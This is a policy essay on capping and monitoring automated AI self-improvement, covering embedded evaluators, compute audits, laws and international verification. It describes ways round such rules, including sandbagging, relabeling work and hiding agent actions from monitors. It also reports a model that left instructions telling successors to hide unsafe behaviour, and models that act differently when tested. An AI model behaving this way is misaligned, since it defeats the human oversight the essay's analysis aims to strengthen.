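None of the three companies appears to have declared that a model has crossed its main self-improvement threshold. OpenAI's only known Critical designation is for Astra, in cybersecurity. Anthropic came closest to doing so with its August estimate, and METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Models could still be close to the main thresholds. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

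The companies have changed their rules as their models improved. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its policy in under five months, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules 11 days after saying it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It has also proposed basing industry-wide thresholds on a different quantity, perplexity.

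None of this proves that a company moved a threshold to avoid crossing it. The clearest weakening came when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which changed its response to crossing a threshold rather than the threshold itself. OpenAI had said in advance that it would revise its framework before reaching Critical. Early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist, so some needed correcting. Google DeepMind's tracked levels, for instance, seem to make its framework stricter.

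A company that rewrites a rule just before it would apply to the company's own model is asking for a lot of trust. It could earn some of that trust by testing its newest model against both versions of the rule and publishing the results. If the model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why it no longer needed to stop.

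## How caps and triggers can be enforced

Outsiders can read a company's thresholds, but checking whether the company follows them is much harder. A carmaker earns nothing from a new car until it sells one, so a regulator can buy one and test it. But an AI developer can use a new model to help build the next model, and so benefit from it for months before anyone outside the company has used it.

Published reports only partly solve this. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line because it shows that a long report can still be incomplete. An inspector who wants more than the company's own account has to work inside the company, test its models, audit its chips, talk to its staff or obtain technical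 proof of what its hardware is running.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers used to work mainly from documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its evidence included five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Reviewers who rely on documents and answers can find flaws in an argument, but they can't search for evidence the company hasn't provided.

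An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei wants these evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under a waiting period, they could check whether staff had refrained from using a new model.

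Outside evaluators' access varies a lot. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The exclusion of model architecture could matter for a cap on effective compute, because assessors who can't see how a model is built would struggle to check claims about its algorithms' efficiency.

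OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team embedded at OpenAI that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, the sabotage people fear most when AI systems improve AI. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo might therefore conclude that a particular model did not tamper with its successor during the agreed period, but it could not rule out tampering by other models or at other times.

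The assessors also have limited contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, and that none of the outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

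Apollo's right to explain what it could not examine is valuable because without it, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was unable to look. METR and Redwood Research lacked that right in their three-week pilot at OpenAI over the summer. They gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

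Team size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Krell is probably right about a general audit, where the team doesn't know in advance which problems to look for, but enforcing a single rule about a single model is a much smaller job.

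AI companies currently pick their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence among the things evaluators need. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These help, but a law could go further and have a public agency certify and assign evaluators. Some critics would then worry that the companies might capture the agency.

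### Tests, chips, staff and hardware

A test before a model's first internal use can show roughly what the model is able to do, but not what the company later does with it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. They tested public models, while a loop in which AI systems improve AI may depend on unreleased ones.

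Compute accounts show how a developer used its chips' time. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 50 million for customers, 15 million for safety research, 4 million for capability research and 2 million idle or under repair. That leaves 1 million unexplained, equal to about 1,400 chips running all month. The gap could be due to sloppy bookkeeping or to a large team of AI systems doing undeclared research.

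Such accounts suit a rule about shares of compute, such as the compute floors the AI Futures Project proposes. They are much less useful for enforcing a waiting period, because a new model might need very few chips to find a better training method. They also miss any chips the developer rents under someone else's name.

Employees can report things that no record shows, for example that a manager told them to describe capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties are harsh enough. OpenAI's approved list makes this kind of reporting harder, because a worried employee who is not on it can't discuss anything substantive with Apollo in private. Whistleblowing may also become less effective as a loop becomes more automated, because fewer people will see what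 happens in it.

Technical proofs rely less on anyone's honesty. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running, which an inspector can check against an approved program. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the model or the data. The AI Futures Project expects that a company would have to physically tamper with its own data centres to defeat these methods, and considers that unlikely. But a proof that the chips are running an approved model doesn't show whether someone is using the model to write advertisements or code for training AI.

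### One audit

Suppose a law bans the use of a new model, B, for capability research for 90 days. B finishes training on 1 March. Staff may use it immediately for safety work and office work, but they may use only the older model, A, to help improve the next model, C. In mid-April an inspector reviews the previous month's activity.

The inspector starts with four sets of records:

- the log of every session with B, including who or what started it and what it produced;
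- the scheduler's list of which programs ran on which chips;
- the code repository, which records who or what made each change;
- the origin of each batch of C's training data.

Comparing these records can reveal gaps. If an AI agent changed C's training code and the logs for A and B show no matching session, some log is incomplete. Incomplete logs are a realistic worry because METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring.

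B had 2 million sessions during the month, too many to read, so the inspector uses an AI classifier to sort them. The classifier uses both what the user asked for and where the output went. If 1% of the sessions were banned work, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 18,000 banned sessions and 39,600 permitted ones. Fewer than a third of the flags are correct, so people have to read a sample of the flagged sessions before accusing anyone.

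The inspector also reads some sessions at random, in case the classifier misses some kinds of banned work. If 1% of all sessions are banned work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the sample has to be about 3,000. Even a sample that large can miss the most important sessions, since one that discovers a better training algorithm may matter more than 10,000 that fix small bugs. It therefore makes sense to also trace every important change to C back to the model that contributed to it.

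Some sessions will be hard to classify. Suppose B wrote a program that detects cheating during training, which is the kind of mixed case that makes a safety exemption difficult. The inspector can again look at where the output goes. Using the detector to monitor existing models is safety work, but feeding its verdicts into C's training signal would probably make C more capable. The rule could permit the first use at once and the second only after day 90, although this might delay a real safety improvement by several weeks. For harder cases, the inspector could use an idea from the AI Futures Project, which proposes that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by building a safety project's capability insights into its frontier models.

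Finally, the inspector discovers that an engineer had B rewrite part of C's training code, which now runs 8% faster. Deleting the code removes most of the advantage, though the engineer will remember the idea. The law could also restart B's 90 days. If the company reported the mistake itself, these two steps may be enough.

Fines for deliberate breaches must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a breach is worth $500 million and inspectors catch one in four, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. Today's embedded evaluators could publish a finding that a breach occurred, subject to redactions, but they couldn't impose penalties.

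The AI Futures Project believes auditors could learn to classify AI research "with some iteration". That may be right, but no one seems to have published a trial. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a good opportunity to run one.

### Ways round a rule

The simplest way to evade a cap or trigger is to relabel capability research as something else. Classifying work by where its output goes makes this harder. The AI Futures Project prefers requiring companies to publish their safety research, which would give them less to gain from relabeling. So far, the case for publication rests on reasoning about incentives.

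A developer could also move the work to a contractor. Auditors can look for this by tracing payments and data transfers. Even the AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would not stop a contractor from selling the developer an idea, so the rule would also have to apply to everyone with access to the new model. Moving the work to another country is harder to prevent. Lawmakers can make the duty apply to a company wherever its staff and chips are, but their inspectors may have no right to enter a building abroad. There is little evidence yet for either remedy.

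Splitting one large gain into many small ones is the easiest evasion to counter, because inspectors can measure every update against a fixed baseline. This follows from arithmetic, as long as the test is good enough. If the test has an error of 2 points, an inspector can't detect a single 1-point update but can clearly detect the 10-point gain from ten of them.

The most worrying problem is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. A company might train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, or a model might do so on its own. The AI Futures Project suggests giving the model extra training on research tasks before testing it, which should bring out hidden ability, and having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that anyone trained the model to underperform. An inspector could also compare the test result with the model's daily work, and would have reason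 to suspect the model or its developer if the model failed a coding test but wrote most of the company's code.

Some experimental evidence supports the extra training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training the models on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back. However, these models had learned a simple trick and were not trying to resist the extra training, which a more capable model might do.

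Recent findings make resistance by models more plausible. UA.News describes OpenAI findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Neither result shows a model failing a research test to get under a cap, but both are reasons not to rely on a test score alone.

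### What the law requires

As of late 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States appears to limit how much capability a developer may add, or to require developers to wait before using a new model to develop the next one. The American state laws are mostly about assessment and reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant to a loop because it covers internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that addresses the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't give the state power to halt training, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the fine in the audit above.

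A company can also meet such a duty only on paper. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups all three states' laws as transparency laws, which he thinks are no longer enough.

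As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another California measure, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That could lead to more outside inspection, but only of developers that volunteered. In his November essay, Amodei opposes this kind of bargain, arguing that complying with AI rules should not shield a company from liability.

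The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers, and it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these powers concern the European market, so a model that an American company keeps for its own research largely falls outside them, and the Commission can't order that company to stop training.

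The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of keeping that promise. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments.

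Courts can also act, usually after the event. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. If a company's AI-improvement loop sped up without harming anyone outside the company, a prosecutor would have far fewer grounds for a case.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests for several dangers, including automated research, and a government power to block deployment. A developer could still have used a blocked model for internal research. His later principles, from November of the same year, would close that gap by also covering internal training and use.

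Congress could pass something like this, but probably not soon. The new Congress first meets in January 2027, so it has no bills yet. Bills from the outgoing Congress, including the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

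Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress could win majorities that large. Both would make a later cap easier to enforce, though neither is itself a cap.

### Verification between states

A government that enforces limits only at home still has to worry about what its rivals are doing. If the United States and China could each verify that the other was observing a limit, both could keep it in place for much longer than either would dare to alone.

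A government could defeat the checks much more easily than a company could. A company that wanted to fake its records would need its own staff to open the machines, and one of them might reveal it. A government could order the same tampering, jail anyone who revealed it, and interfere with the chips before they reached the data centre. The two sides would also have to agree on inspectors, and each would fear that inspections were a cover for stealing its methods. The AI Futures Project notes that AI systems could help reduce this fear, because inspectors could wipe an AI auditor's memory after it had read the secrets.

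The group therefore wants governments to develop hardware-based checks, such as network taps that monitor the traffic between chips. Training a large model requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less communication between chips, so a tap could help show that a data centre was only running existing models. This would not stop a loop completely, because AI agents doing research are also existing models being run, and some of their experiments need very few chips.

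Chips that inspectors don't know about are another problem. Even with the 98.5% assurance imagined in Plan A, if a country had 10 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a large data centre. Amodei has urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have location verification. That could help inspectors trace American chips abroad, but not chips that China makes itself.

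Few of the means of enforcing caps and triggers exist yet. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but it does not let either country inspect anything. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would be worthwhile, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they recommend that the US government speed up work on verification now. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a crisis forced a deal before verification technology was ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because a softer limit would be too hard to check.

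## Arguments against limits, and arguments that they are too weak

Opponents of limits usually start by pointing out that an American limit on automated improvement loops would bind only companies within reach of American law, because no country can yet inspect another's AI companies.

### Rivals who do not slow down

Their argument has three premises: the American lead is short, China would not slow down if America did, and it would be worse for China to build the most powerful AI first than for American companies to take more risks. According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could close the gap, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. His former AI adviser David Sacks said of Amodei's ideas for federal oversight, "China's gonna win if we do this" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*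 (2026)). Amodei wants limits but agrees with much of this. One of his reasons for rejecting a complete stop, he said in November, is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The same argument applies between American companies, since a cautious company can lose out to its rivals. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delays. A law that covers every American company would solve that problem, and OpenAI wants shared standards for the same reason. But neither would bind a company in China.

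Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimates a slightly shorter lead of 4 to 8 months, and thinks China would need about a year to close the gap if American companies stopped.

The group's two figures imply that a halt would slow Chinese companies to between a third and two thirds of their present pace. At their present pace, they would close the gap in four to eight months, but the group estimates that they would need a year. They would slow down because they distil American models (train new models on their answers) and use American algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal.

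The table assumes a lead of six months and a Chinese pace that falls in proportion as American companies slow down.

| Chinese pace if American companies stop | Time to catch up if they stop | Time to catch up if they go at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as today | 6 months | 12 months |
| Two thirds of today's | 9 months | 18 months |
| Half of today's | 12 months | 24 months |
| A third of today's | 18 months | 36 months |

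In the third row, American companies could stop for one year or go at half speed for two, and either way they gain 12 months and have no lead left. A gentler limit spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't increase it. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a 126-day delay, which is about a third of that. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a long national ban than against Amodei's waiting period. The government could also lift a limit if China came close to overtaking.

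The reply that China would slow down too has weaknesses. After a halt, Chinese companies could still copy the American models already on sale, so they might get most of the way to the frontier at their present speed before slowing down. They could also put more effort into their own research. A company that slows its research but releases its models sooner gives rivals more to distil, and the nine-month rule might have this effect.

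The risk of theft weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a hostile state, so China could get superhuman models soon after those companies do. Slowing down might leave the United States further ahead when it matters most, but only if the companies used the time to improve security. That would take a lot of work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

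Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead over China. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres outside the country, and do more to stop theft and distillation of models. A longer lead would allow a longer delay, but it might also make China less willing to agree to a joint limit, which Amodei also wants.

### Cures that come later

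Amodei has illustrated the harm of delay with the death of his father, who had a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, some people will die because a limit delayed a cure.

If AI will eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, a limit that postpones this by one year would result in 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the limit would still prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

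In an example from the AI Futures Project, regulation cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If a takeover meant extinction, that reduction would justify the resulting delay many times over. Someone who thinks an extra year would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points should oppose the delay. Nobody can measure the reduction, so much of the disagreement is about what people would do with the extra time. The basic case for restraint is that making AI safe takes time, as an Anthropic employee argues in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. An extra year would be worth much less if companies did no more safety work than usual.

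The benefits lost also depend on the kind of limit. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models under any of the caps in this debate, and they probably still have much more to gain from those models. The AI Futures Project's compute floors would reserve 70% of a company's chips for customers. A total ban on better models would sacrifice far more, because it would also rule out cures that today's models can't find.

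### Capture and abuse of power

Sacks calls Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. He expects models to wait in line for tests, and points out that the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft can take years. He also predicts "pure regulatory capture", in which the industry ends up controlling the agency meant to regulate it.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam also expects that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out everyone else.

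Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. This supports covering only frontier companies, as Amodei proposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly suggested duties that start once a company's annual spending on AI research or compute reaches a threshold.

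A spending threshold protects small companies but not a company about to cross it, which may be the next serious competitor. However, a waiting period most burdens the companies whose newest models help most with research. Those companies are probably the leaders, so the law would be an odd way for a leader to protect its position.

Critics on the left also worry about capture but draw the opposite conclusion, that someone other than the AI companies should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design that regulation.

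A government can also misuse a regulator that no company has captured. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that a licensing system would put too much power over a basic technology in one place and invite political pressure from both the industry and its enemies. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but he doesn't think leaving AI alone will work, and he wants private organisations to do much of the checking.

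In June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, causing immediate disruption, according to *AI #173*. The administration said the reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. Officials with this power could use it for worse reasons.

But the White House did this without any law on improvement loops, so opposing a cap doesn't protect companies from arbitrary decisions. A law could even reduce the risk of such decisions if it specified which test a model must pass, how long the regulator has to decide and how a company can appeal, though a vague power to block "unsafe" training would increase it.

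### Rules written too early

Sacks said in May 2025 that AI beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that people were hyping it to a level "there's simply no evidence for". Someone who agrees with him might want to wait, because a rule written before anyone understands the danger may limit the wrong thing. For example, a 2023 law that capped only the size of training runs would have missed the progress reasoning models make by spending more time on each answer. An early rule can also be hard to repeal and can make people feel safer than they are.

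Amodei used to favor starting with laws that required companies to disclose more, then adding binding rules once there was more evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that this order did not fit his own forecast of powerful AI within one or two years. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and stricter rules would probably take at least as long. Amodei has since moved towards binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

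Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, answer the argument for waiting more directly in *Radical Optionality*. They accept that experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and which rules will suit it, but point out that delay has risks too. They also see some merit in the idea that competition rewards safe companies. That idea is weakest when AI systems are used to improve AI, because customers can't punish a company for what it does with a model they have never seen.

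Lawmakers can reduce the risk of limiting the wrong thing by leaving the details to an agency that can change them. Amodei does this with his capability thresholds, for which he gives no values. But the easier it is for an agency to change a rule, the more power its officials have, which Ball and Le Pogam fear. Detailed rules restrain officials but go out of date quickly. A reasonable compromise would be a law that gives an agency freedom within a fixed range and expires after two years unless Congress renews it.

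### Monitoring and caps

These arguments are mostly about caps, because monitoring alone doesn't make a company stop.

| Argument | Against a cap | Against monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals will overtake | Strong against a long national halt, weaker against a short wait | Weak, unless inspectors leak secrets to rivals |
| Delay costs lives | Grows with the length of the delay | Weak, if work continues during tests |
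| Capture and abuse | Strong, because officials can stop a company | Moderate, because companies still have to pay for compliance and show inspectors their secrets |
| Rules come too early | Strong if the law fixes the numbers | Weak, because measurement is how people learn what to limit, though a bad measure can mislead them |

Sacks's queue is an exception. If a company has to wait for a test result before it can do anything with a model, the test works as a temporary cap, even if people call it monitoring.

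### Preparing to slow down before deciding to

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position. It wants the United States to start building the ability to slow AI down, and to decide later whether to use it. Fist and Khan, who work there, start from the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed. The signatories ask the government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development, rather than to slow it immediately.

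Fist and Khan take the possibility of full automation seriously. They cite a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. They also cite an open-ended safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers with similar time managed 23%. A single project of Anthropic's own is thin evidence, and they say it is still unclear how much automation will speed up progress. But they can't rule out weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking. Defenders might then not have time to respond to something like an AI-designed virus.

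Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" policies, which do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Suppose it takes two years to build a system that can verify how companies use their chips, and the government would get six months' warning of a dangerous loop. If the government waits for the warning, the system will be 18 months late. If it starts now and the warning never comes, it will have wasted some money but not delayed any models. Fist and Khan also think good preparation might let AI advance faster and spread more widely than it does today, which should appeal to people who worry about delayed cures.

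The plan has critics on both sides. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that waits for a clear signal may change its mind, or that experts may agree on the signal only after AI has passed more dangerous points. It also argues that slowing down early sets a precedent that makes later slowdowns easier. An opponent of state power could use that as a reason not to prepare at all, since officials are more likely to use a system that already exists. Preparation is low-regret mainly for people who would trust the government with the option. Even so, it seems the best position here for anyone unsure how strong the feedback loop is, because it is much less burdensome than a cap and keeps a later cap possible.

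### Critics who want stricter limits

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought the proposals were far too weak.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams). He is right about the waiting periods alone. Häggström imagines a loop that reaches a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days, and six 90-day waits by at most 540, even if all research stopped during each wait.

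Amodei's defence is that the 14-day rule is only "a first small step" (quoted in Häggström) and that a public agency could extend the legal wait. His fifth principle would also let regulators block training, which could stop a dramatic acceleration if the thresholds were strict. Yoon's "nothing" is therefore an overstatement, but nobody can say how large a one because the proposal contains no numbers.

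Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a different order in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would start again only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

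Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead allows. Amodei replies that a stop is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that people can build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is right about the time needed, no purely national limit is enough, including those his own group has proposed. But if a year or so of extra work would be enough, a pause that used up the whole lead would be a large gamble on China's response.

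Lifland's colleagues Westover and Sheffield fear that case-by-case approval would make dangerous models look safe. How much harm that does depends on how companies treat approved models. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test passes every safe model but catches only half of the dangerous ones. About 2.6% of the models that pass are then dangerous, so the test has roughly halved the danger. But if companies trust the approval enough to give approved models twice as much freedom and drop some of their own checks, they could lose the whole benefit.

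There are two good replies. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules, so they still have a reason to be careful. Lawmakers can also decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. If the regulator must approve every model it can't prove dangerous, Westover and Sheffield's fear is well founded. If the company must prove its model safe and nobody knows how, the regulator refuses, and case-by-case approval works much like the pause Westover and Sheffield would probably prefer. Companies would lobby hardest against that version because it is harder on them.

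### What Anthropic says and what it lobbies for

Bullock, LawAI's senior policy director, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doesn't believe Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he complains that the company has used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", a draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He thinks Anthropic's lobbying fits a company that wants to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

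Sacks made a similar complaint in June from the other side of the debate. He said Anthropic warns about the end of humanity and then "race[s] ahead anyway" (Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*).

Anthropic had answered an earlier version of Bullock's charge in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft was an attempt to put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything it wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, disagreed, arguing that when a company circulates a bill, people take it as what the company is asking for, and later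 negotiations start from there.

Cimino's explanation is plausible for the missing waiting period, since Amodei had only just begun to argue for pacing. It is less convincing for the limits on state laws and on the government's power to block models, because the draft included them. Amodei's November essay suggests that he opposes both limits. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says campaigning for his five principles will be one of his top priorities.

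All of this affects how much weight to put on a company's promise to support the principles, but not whether the principles are good. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though he says he would love to be wrong. As a test, he has proposed that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.
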